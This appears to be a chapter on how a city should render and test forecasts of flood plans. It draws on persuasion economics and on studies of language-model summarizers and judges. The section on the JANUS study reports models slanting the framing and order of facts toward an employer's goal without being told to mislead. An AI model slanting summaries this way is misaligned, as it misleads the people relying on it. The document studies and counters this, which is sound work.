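In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether one person can persuade another who reasons perfectly and knows about the attempt. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run but must report the result honestly. The numbers in their example also apply to plans.

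Suppose a search produces 1,000 plans, of which 300 are good. The council knows this proportion but not which plans are good, and it approves any plan that has at least a 50% chance of being good. The renderer wants as many approvals as possible. It labels all 300 good plans "favorable", along with three sevenths of the 700 bad ones, which is another 300. The council knows that the renderer works this way, so when it sees the label it calculates

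$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{"favorable"}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = 50\%$$

and approves the plan.

| What the renderer reveals | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Correct verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Which plans are good | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The "favorable" label | 300 | 300 | 700 |

With the label, the council approves 60% of plans even though it knows that only 30% are good. It reaches 700 correct verdicts, the same number it would reach by rejecting every plan unread, so the rendering helps only the proposers. Labeling one more bad plan would push the chance that a labeled plan is good just below 50%, and the council would then reject all 601 labeled plans.

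The renderer can produce the bottom row of the table with a true label, just by choosing 95% as the cutoff. The label might then mean "nobody dies in at least 95% of futures", which is true of the sea wall but also of Plan C, the plan from the search that kills 1,000 people in 9 futures out of 1,000. The bottom row results if every good plan passes this test and so do 300 bad plans whose disasters occur in at most 5% of futures.

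A council can defend itself by demanding more certainty. If it approves only plans with at least a 75% chance of being good, the renderer can get only 100 bad plans approved along with the 300 good ones, and the council gets 900 verdicts right. This works only if the council sticks to its standard, because a renderer that expects it to accept 60% will include enough bad plans to lower the chance to 60%.

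Kamenica and Gentzkow's result assumes that the renderer chooses a method in advance and can't then distort or hide the findings. They argue that this is often realistic. For instance, major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. They also prove that the persuader gains at least as much under this assumption as under any other rules of communication. If the city makes the wall's builder fix a method in advance but lets the builder choose it, the builder is in the strongest position the theory allows. Advance commitment stops the builder from picking a statistic after seeing the forecast, but the builder can still pick the 95th percentile because walls usually look good on it.

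### When silence counts against the proposer

The council may be able to force a proposer to reveal bad news by assuming the worst about anything left out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzed a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes that any missing fact is very bad, and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. (The economist Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year.)

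Suppose each plan has a safety grade from 1 to 5, all equally common, and proposers may leave it blank. If everyone left it blank, the council would guess 3, so proposers with a 4 or 5 would reveal their grades. The council would then guess 2 for a blank, the average of the remaining grades, so proposers with a 3 would reveal theirs too. That would lower the guess to 1.5, so proposers with a 2 would reveal theirs, and only those with a 1 would leave it blank.

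*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested almost exactly this game with 324 people over 45 rounds. Senders saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent. They earned more when the receiver guessed high, while receivers earned more for accurate guesses. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most senders with a 2 stayed silent, which earned them more because receivers guessed too high. Play reached the predicted result only when people switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Showing people overall statistics late in the session on how often senders disclosed each number wasn't enough.

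A council won't get that kind of practice, because it votes on a sea wall perhaps once in a generation and may wait 20 years to learn the outcome. There is evidence of the same problem outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues note that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, and that lower-ranked business schools are less likely to post their rankings on their websites. The city could do the skeptical reasoning for the council by printing the worst plausible value in any blank. If a proposer leaves out the average for the worst 1% of futures, the form might read, "Not reported. Assume at least 1,000 deaths."

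The argument also assumes that the judge knows what information the proposer has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that full disclosure can break down otherwise, since a silent proposer may have nothing to report. A shared world model removes much of this excuse. Anyone can calculate the worst 1% of outcomes from the rollouts, so the proposer has no innocent reason to leave it out. But if the model doesn't cover the villages outside the city, the wall's builder can truthfully say they don't know what would happen there.

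A proposer can also reveal everything in a form that is hard to use. In an experiment in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time and profited from doing so. The wall's builder could similarly answer a question about deaths with 200 district totals and leave the council to add them up.

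### Two renderers with opposite aims

The city could instead let the wall's supporters and opponents each make a rendering. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that more competition tends to reveal more information when each side can choose any method, including one that depends on what the other side's method finds.

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested competition with 197 students. A receiver guessed the color of a ball drawn at random from a box of three red balls and seven blue ones. A sender, paid whenever the receiver guessed red, chose one of three detectors. One was always right, one reported 20% of blue balls as red, and one reported nothing. In some sessions, a second sender, paid when the receiver guessed blue, saw the first report and then chose from a matching set, in which the faulty detector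 reported 20% of red balls as blue.

Receivers guessed correctly 86% of the time with one sender and 93% of the time with two opposed senders. In theory, receivers with two senders should always have been right, because the threat of contradiction should make the first sender choose the perfect detector. But the first sender still chose the faulty detector most often, though less often than when alone. About three quarters of the gain in information came from what the second sender added. So an opponent seems to help mainly by supplying missing facts, and much less by making the first side more honest.

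The two senders in the experiment wanted exactly opposite guesses, but the firms behind Plans A and B both want the city to spend money. Neither has much reason to point out that doing nothing is cheaper, or that both plans might flood the villages. Someone would also have to represent the taxpayers and the villagers.

Adding more sides can also leave the judge worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when verifiable information is costly to disclose, because each side may reveal less if it expects the others to reveal more. The city can reduce this risk by giving every side free access to the rollouts and to someone who can analyze them.

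### What a goal does to a language model's summary

If a language model writes the rendering, the city's instructions to the model may matter as much as who runs it. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how a model's account of fixed facts changes when the model learns that its employer wants a particular decision.

They wrote 160 scenarios across eight fields, such as finance, health care and public policy. In each, somebody faces a decision, such as whether to join an insurance plan, and the model receives six facts, three in favor and three against. GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, and the researchers checked them all. The test then has three steps:

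1. A program shuffles the six facts, without marking which are favorable.
2. The model summarizes them twice, in separate runs. One instruction asks for a concise summary to support the decision. The other gives the model a role and a goal, for example that of an enrollment specialist whose program wants more families to join. Neither instruction tells the model to mislead anyone.
3. Another language model matches each sentence to the original facts and rates its wording. A program then compares the two summaries on five measures.

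The researchers tested 12 model configurations, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two.

| Measure | How it is scored | Average change with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favorable facts included, minus the share of adverse facts | +0.006 |
| Emphasis | Text about favorable facts minus text about adverse ones, as a share of both | +0.056 |
| Ordering | How often a favorable fact comes before an adverse one | +0.106 |
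| Specificity | Share of the original numbers lost | +0.016 |
| Framing | Wording of each fact, from −1 (hurts the goal) to 1 (helps it) | +0.202 |

The models rarely omitted adverse facts, including 99.6% of them under the neutral instruction and 98.5% with a goal. But with a goal, they put favorable facts ahead of adverse ones in about 11 more pairs out of 100, and their wording shifted as much as if one neutral statement in five had become favorable. The change in framing was statistically significant for all 12 configurations, the change in ordering for 11, and the change in emphasis for 7.

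In one example, a model described an insurance plan with the goal of increasing enrollment. The plan limited a family's yearly costs to $8,900 and gave no cover outside its network except in listed emergencies. The model wrote that the limit was "just $8,900" and called the emergency exception a "safety net". A model working for the wall's builder could write that the wall fails in "just 20 of 1,000 futures". A checker who only confirmed that all the facts were present would approve both descriptions.

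Bigger models weren't consistently more neutral, and reasoning increased distortion in some models and reduced it in others. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest average distortion over the five measures (0.042), and DeepSeek v4 with reasoning had the highest (0.114). Newer models may do better. Distortion was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios, and for most models it was close to zero in legal ones.

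The framing scores came from a small model, Qwen3 8B, which agreed with the researchers' own labels in 79 of 100 cases. To check whether the scores matter to readers, two people compared pairs of summaries without knowing which summary was written with a goal. They picked that summary as more misleading in 56% of judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14% on the 25 pairs with the lowest.

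Giannouris and colleagues also told two small models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any. This cut the framing shift by nearly two thirds, from 0.185 to 0.065 in one model and from 0.234 to 0.087 in the other. The instruction is so easy to add that the city should always include it, but a fixed template is safer because it leaves the model no choice about the order or the wording.

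### Shifts without any goal

A neutral instruction doesn't guarantee a neutral summary. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labeled each original and each summary positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. Some of those differences may be labeling errors.

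| Share of summaries with a changed label | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the direction of the changes is worth checking in any model. The most common change was from positive to neutral for reviews and from negative to neutral for interviews. A renderer that makes its source more neutral could make the night the wall fails sound like an administrative problem. About 6% of summaries also followed the beginning of the source noticeably more closely than the middle, so the order in which the renderer receives the facts could matter too.

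People add their own slant as well. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, the newest from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. They counted a summary as framed if it pushed the reader toward one interpretation, for example by using loaded words or assigning blame. In one case, the human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model wrote instead that South Africa "has been hit by a growing scandal".

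By this measure, human writers framed about 31% of summaries on health and science and 53% on politics. The larger models often exceeded these rates, and nearly all of them did on politics. Smaller models framed less, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Models trained on the human summaries also framed less than the same models without that training. Three language models labeled the summaries, and the researchers adjusted the rates using 320 summaries that experts had labeled. The city shouldn't assume that a person or a model will be neutral because nobody has given them a goal.

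### Independent offices and paid consultants

Governments have long had to decide who should present a forecast. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, partly to avoid depending on the president's budget staff for figures. The office estimates what bills would cost but doesn't recommend for or against them. Leaders of the House and Senate appoint its director.

The office has published figures that embarrassed the people who chose its director. In 2017, under a director appointed by Republican leaders, it estimated that the Republicans' main health care bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. But independence didn't make its forecasts accurate. In 2010 it expected about twice as many people to use the new health insurance marketplaces in 2016 as eventually did.

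Proposers have also learned to write bills that suit the office's methods. Its main cost figure usually covers ten years. A long-term care program that Congress passed in 2010 would have collected premiums for five years before paying any benefits, so it appeared to reduce deficits by about $70 billion in the first decade. The office had no stake in the bill and warned that the program would increase deficits later. But the bill's drafters knew that the ten-year figure would be the headline number, and it still counted toward the savings in the larger health care law. The government decided in 2011 that the program was unworkable, and Congress later repealed it.

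Environmental impact statements, which describe what a project such as a road or a mine would do to its surroundings, often involve much less separation. In the European Union, the developer normally supplies the report, often by paying consultants, and a public authority reviews it. In the United States, a federal agency is responsible for the statement but can let the developer prepare it under supervision. Consultants know the project well, but they depend on developers for future work.

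In 1991, the ecologist Ralf Buckley published an audit that compared numerical predictions in Australian environmental impact statements with what happened. Average accuracy was 44%, where 100% would be a perfect prediction. It was 33% when the damage turned out worse than predicted and 53% in other cases. We would expect this pattern if developers' money encouraged optimism, but the audit had no comparison group of independent authors, so it can't show that money was the cause. It also concerns the forecasts themselves more than how the authors presented them.

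Even an independent office may sometimes give in to pressure, but it can still be very useful. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an official report that is genuine with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the interested party wants. In the example of the 1,000 plans, an honest renderer would label only the good ones "favorable", while a renderer captured by the interested party would give every plan that label. If the renderer for each plan has a 10% chance of being captured, about 370 plans get the label and 81% of them are good. If the chance is three sevenths, or about 43%, the council again approves 600 plans, half of them bad.

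### Workable rules for the city

For the flood plans, the best arrangement is probably a separate renderer working under rules that make its independence matter less. The city could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the method before anyone sees a forecast.** People with no stake in either plan should draft it, since a method fixed in advance still favors whoever chose it. Supporters and opponents can object to the draft. The city should release the final version only after proposers have submitted their plans, so that nobody can design a plan around the headline figure.
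2. **Keep the renderer blind.** It shouldn't know who proposed each plan or which one the mayor prefers. A program can call them "Plan X" and "Plan Y", put them in random order and remove the sponsors' names.
3. **Limit what the renderer writes.** A program copies the figures into fixed sentences, and the renderer writes only the scenes. The proposers and the world model's operator can correct factual errors, but every correction goes on the public record.
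4. **Let each side reply.** Supporters and opponents each get half a page, clearly marked as theirs, to point out what the rendering leaves out. Someone from the villages should get the same space.
5. **Publish the code and the raw forecast.** The release should include the model's settings and random seeds (the numbers that let someone else reproduce the same rollouts), as well as every draft of the rendering.

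Blinding should help, but it has limits, because anyone who reads the plans can see that one of them is a wall. In a check on the JANUS facts, a model given the employer's goal correctly identified whether a fact helped or hurt that goal 95% of the time. A renderer that doesn't know the goal has less information for slanting the text and no known preference to please. If newspapers have reported the mayor's preference, the city can hire a renderer from elsewhere or use a language model with no access to the news.

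Publishing the records helps only if people can use them. Few residents will download 4 terabytes, so the city should also release a small table with one row for each of the 2,000 rollouts, showing deaths, lost homes, costs and any flooding in the villages. A villager with a spreadsheet could sort the table by deaths and find the 20 rollouts in which the wall fails. The city should release it at least a month before the vote so that people have time to object.

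## Testing whether the rendering changed the verdict

Even if the city follows all these rules, a well-meaning renderer could write a page that pushes the judge toward one plan. The city can check for this by giving a judge the same forecast in two renderings and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### The paired test

Two flood plans give too few verdicts to measure anything, so the city should test its judge on many forecasts. Suppose it takes 200 plans from its automated search and has a language model approve or reject each one:

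1. A program renders each forecast twice with the same facts and layout. One rendering gives the number of people who die, and the other gives the number who survive.
2. The judge gives a verdict on each rendering in a separate conversation.
3. The judge also receives an exact copy of one rendering and gives another verdict.
4. The analysts count how often the verdict changes between the two wordings, and how often it changes between the identical copies.

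Here are some invented results:

| | Approved when the page gives deaths | Rejected when the page gives deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Approved when the page gives survivors | 96 | 24 |
| Rejected when the page gives survivors | 8 | 72 |

Reporting deaths instead of survivors turns 24 approvals into rejections and 8 rejections into approvals. So 32 of the 200 verdicts (16%) flip, and the approval rate falls from 60% to 52%.

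If the wording made no difference, we would expect about as many flips in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test measures how far the results depart from this:

$$\frac{(24 - 8)^2}{24 + 8} = 8.0$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large only about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005).

McNemar's test detects only a net shift. If 16 approvals had become rejections and 16 rejections had become approvals, the statistic would be zero, even though the wording might have decided many of those verdicts. The identical copies help measure the effect that the test misses. If 5% of verdicts flip between identical copies, the wording explains about 11 of the 16 points. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call this difference the "excess". To test whether chance could explain it, they shuffle which answers count as repeats and which as responses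 to the changed prompt, and recalculate the excess 10,000 times.

Noise varies between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports average flip rates of about 3% for one judge and 6% to 8% for another over ten reruns of the same comparisons. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models changed no verdicts on 100 pairs of answers when they saw each pair again in the same order. When the order was reversed, each model changed between 19 and 47 verdicts.

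A very noisy judge can seem unaffected by wording. A judge that tossed a coin would flip half its verdicts whether or not the wording changed, so the excess flips from rewording would be zero. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 judges answer each item four times, twice under each of two instructions. They drew no conclusions about a judge on any task where it agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. Rewording the instruction reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was about three times as large for rating summaries from 1 to 5 as for the next most affected task. Rating summaries was still the most affected task when the ratings were reduced to two categories, so the length of the scale wasn't the only cause.

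### Testing people

A council member who reads "10 deaths" and then "999,990 survivors" will probably notice that the forecasts are the same and repeat the first verdict. Researchers therefore usually assign people to groups at random and show each group only one wording.

Showing each version to a different group takes more people. If 200 residents read about survivors, another 200 read about deaths, and their approval rates were again 60% and 52%, the p-value would be about 0.11, so the gap could well be due to chance. The city also couldn't tell whose verdict the wording had changed, and changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the approval rates. Alternatively, the same residents could read the other version a few weeks later, when they have forgotten the details. Some will have changed their minds for unrelated reasons, so a control group should read the same version both times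 to measure how often that happens.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) compared models with 198 students. Every student first answered questions about what a program would save in a disease outbreak and a financial crisis, then questions about what a storm and a wildfire would destroy. Among decisions made with little extra information, students chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the questions about saving. The wording could have caused this difference, but so could the topics or the students' fatigue by the later questions.

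A language model can judge both versions on the same day if each is shown in a new conversation, because its earlier answer won't be visible to it. But collecting 1,000 answers from one model tests only one judge, unlike asking 1,000 residents. The city has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

### Checking that the renderings are equivalent

The paired test assumes that both renderings carry the same information. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two versions of a dilemma in which people vote for A or B, and anyone who votes for B dies if too few people choose it. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with one version and 68.8% with the other. Wang and Zhang call the versions logically equivalent, but they are equivalent only if the reader fills in several gaps.

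| | Version with 4.3% choosing B | Version with 68.8% choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| People who choose A | Explicitly safe | Safe only by inference |
| People who choose B, if B wins | Safe only by inference | Explicitly safe, like everyone else |
| Exactly half choose B | No deaths mentioned | Not covered |
| Who votes | Every living person | Not stated |

A model that saw only the second version couldn't be certain that choosing A was safe. Part of the 64.5-point gap may therefore be a sensible response to different information. The gap was also much smaller when the model reasoned before answering (0.3% against 25.4%) than when it didn't (5.4% against 81.1%), though the two groups of trials may have contained different models.

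Small omissions could spoil the flood test in the same way. "10 deaths" and "999,990 survivors" are equivalent only if both pages give the city's population. To check, one analyst could try to write the survivor page using only the death page, and another could try the reverse. If either analyst can't do it, the pages contain different information, and a judge may have a good reason to change its verdict. The instructions to the judge need checking too. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one instruction had reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

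Loaded words are harder to classify. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models political questions that differed only in terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. In multiple-choice questions the rate was 20.9% for GPT-6 Luna but at most 0.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers acknowledge that such terms aren't strictly equivalent, since each can carry its own assumptions. A page that calls Plan B's evacuations "displacement" may likewise suggest that people will lose their homes for good, so it would be better to state how many nights they spend away.

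### How models respond to gains and losses

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, ran a test much like the city's. They wrote 240 situations in which somebody faces an important decision, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. One version of each gives the chance of success ("60%"), and the other gives the chance of not succeeding ("40%"). Seven models gave a recommendation of "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

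The recommendation differed between the success and failure wordings in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording. To check for noise, the researchers gave three of the models conversational versions of some of the prompts. Answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for different wordings.

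The wording affected the models' risk ratings more when success was unlikely. Wording that described failure raised the ratings by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. This suggests the effect would be small for a wall with a 98% chance of holding, although the researchers tested nothing above 80%.

Chandramouli and Gernand used choices closer to the famous disease problem, each with a safe option and a gamble. Six models that answered without first reasoning chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the outcomes were described as losses. People shift in the same direction, but models may shift further. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of moral decisions in which framing shifted models' responses by 45% and people's by 5%.

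Reasoning may make a judge less sensitive to gain and loss wording. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models in which those that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected by it. GPT-5 also reasons, so its rate of 33.4% seems to conflict with this finding. This may be because Zhang and colleagues allowed "uncertain" as an answer, which would reveal shifts too small to reverse a forced choice.

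Some newer judges are less affected by the order of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and when the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Typed decision models are 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models, so a city with a million plans to screen might want to use one, but it should be especially careful about the tone of its scenes.

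### Sponsors, earlier scores and leading questions

The text around a forecast can also change the verdict. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Average agreement was above 90% when the prompt named no author, but it fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and at 0% when the prompt attributed it to a Chinese person.

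These models are old, but the test is easy to repeat. The city can attach the wall builder's name to half the forecasts, chosen at random, and a rival's name to the rest, then swap the names and count how many verdicts change. Since anyone can calculate the figures from the rollouts, the sponsor's identity shouldn't affect the verdict.

If an automated search revises a low-scoring plan and sends it back with its old score attached, the old score may lower the new one. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this by having eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average, and the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. In a closer test of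 GPT-4.1 on one text, it hardly mattered whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9.

A false label from an earlier judge can mislead a later one in a similar way. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort marketing messages into three categories. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without seeing a label, it moved 17 (10.2%) to the wrong category when the prompt gave that category as the earlier verdict. In a separate set of messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. A second judge who sees the first judge's verdict on the sea wall is therefore a weaker check than one who doesn't.

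The wording of a question can also suggest an answer to the judge. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models about law, medicine and finance in many wordings, such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 52% to 61%, and no model answered every version of even one case correctly.

That zero sounds worse than it is, because each case had at least 54 yes-or-no versions. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get a perfect score on only about 58% of cases. The models were also barely better than a coin toss on average, and had to answer without reasoning. The multiple-choice results are more informative, with accuracy of 55% to 62% when the question was neutral and 70% to 90% when it named the right answer. The city should therefore ask "Which plan is better,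 A or B?" instead of "Is Plan A better?", and swap the order of the plans in half the trials.

### What an AI judge can read for itself

A language model can read accounts of all 2,000 rollouts instead of a one-page summary, or write a program that sorts them by deaths and finds the 20 in which the wall fails. The renderer therefore has fewer decisions to make about what to leave out. The language model can also judge the same plan from a table, from a set of scenes and from a list of statistics, though doing all three would exhaust a council.

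The judge now makes some of those decisions itself. If its program calculates only average deaths, it reduces the forecasts to 10 and 11, as a careless renderer would. The city should save the program with the verdict and test whether the verdict changes when the data file's column is labeled "survivors" instead of "deaths".

Reading more doesn't reliably protect a model from framing. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, models could open some of seven cards with further facts about the two options. The table shows how many percentage points less often they chose the safe option when the options were framed as losses.

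| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The gap shrank in most models but ended up larger in GPT-4o-mini. Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with framing. Most of the extra facts counted against the gamble, and when models could open three or four cards, they opened the one about the worst case at least 90% of the time. Such facts would push a model toward the safe option whatever the original wording.

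### Which remedies work

The remedies below come from different experiments, so only rows with the same measure are comparable.

| Remedy | What researchers measured | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the chances of success and failure together | Recommendations that differ between wordings | 34.2% | 6.7% |
| Tell the model to work out both chances itself | Recommendations that differ between wordings | 34.2% | 22.8% |
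| Have the model reword the question and revise its answer | Gap in social bias between wordings | 100% | 8% |
| Warn the model to ignore an earlier score | Average drop in score | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Have the model reason step by step about an earlier score | Average drop in score | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The simplest remedy, stating both probabilities, also has the best support. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the two versions disagreed no more often than repeats of a single version had. This fits the earlier advice to give both deaths and survivors. Asking the model to state both probabilities itself was much less effective.

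The third row shows the method from *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026). The model answers a question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, writes a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. The 92% reduction comes from a benchmark on social stereotypes. Gains on two other benchmarks were smaller, and most of the tests used small models. DeFrame also takes four requests per question. For the flood plans, a program could print both framings instead, which would take fewer requests and keep the model's own values from entering through a guideline.

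Warnings about earlier scores had mixed results. In the scoring test, which used one text and GPT-4.1, neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop. On the marketing messages, the same warning prevented the loss of accuracy. The city can avoid the problem by leaving out the earlier score.

Averaging reduces noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote over 11 trials was enough, on average, to match the verdict from 50 trials 95% of the time. But taking repeated votes on one rendering can strengthen a framing effect. Suppose a judge approves a plan 70% of the time when it reads about survivors and 40% when it reads about deaths. A majority of 11 votes would approve it 92% of the time with survivors and 25% with deaths, so the gap grows from 30 points to about 68.

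Averaging over both renderings removes the advantage of choosing one of them, but somebody still has to choose which renderings to include. If nine out of ten emphasize the wall's 98% chance of holding, their average will favor the wall. The experiments above didn't test this kind of averaging, so its practical benefit is uncertain.

The city could also have the judge abstain when its verdicts on the two renderings disagree. In the invented test, this would send 32 of 200 plans to a person. At the same rate, a search through a million plans would send 160,000, which is far too many, so the search could instead reject those plans and have people review only the finalists. Letting the model decide when to abstain would be risky, since 98% of the changes that Zhang and colleagues recorded were into or out of "uncertain".

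A disagreement may also mean that the choice is close. Lukassen and colleagues found that in most of their tests, the verdicts that flipped were mainly ones the typed decision models had been unsure about. If a judge who cares mostly about average deaths wavers between plans that average 10 and 11 deaths, the council should learn that the plans are nearly tied on that measure.

### Planting a known fault

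A judge can pass every paired test and still be wrong because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, a judge that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings gets a perfect score for consistency. For example, if every rendering leaves out the villages that a plan would flood, the judge may approve the plan every time.

The city can test for this kind of failure by putting a known bad outcome into some forecasts and counting how often the judge finds it. Lukassen and colleagues use a small version of this test, taken from an existing benchmark. They break the reasoning in the better of two answers, leave its conclusion intact, and see whether the judge switches to the other answer.

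For the flood plans, the analysts could take 100 forecasts that the judge has approved. In 50 of them, they change 20 of the 1,000 rollouts so that 200 villagers drown. They then run the renderer and the judge on all 100. Here are some invented results for the 50 altered forecasts:

| Stage | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Analysts plant the deaths | 50 |
| The deaths appear in the rendering | 40 |
| The judge reports them | 36 |

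The judge found 36 of the 50 planted faults (72%). Of the other 14, the renderer lost ten and the judge overlooked four, so the city should fix the renderer first. The 50 unaltered forecasts show how often the judge raises a false alarm, which matters because a judge that objected to every plan would find every fault. A perfect score wouldn't prove that the judge is reliable, because a judge that misses 2% of such faults still has about a 36% chance of finding all 50.

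The faults should vary in size, place and year, and include small errors such as the lost minus sign that misled Behavior Judge. They must also be consistent with the rest of the rollout. If 200 villagers drown but the village's population stays the same, the judge may notice the mismatch without noticing the flood. People who had no part in designing the template should choose the faults, since its designers would probably think of harms that it already covers. Reports on real floods in other cities are a good source, because they describe deaths that planners there failed to foresee.
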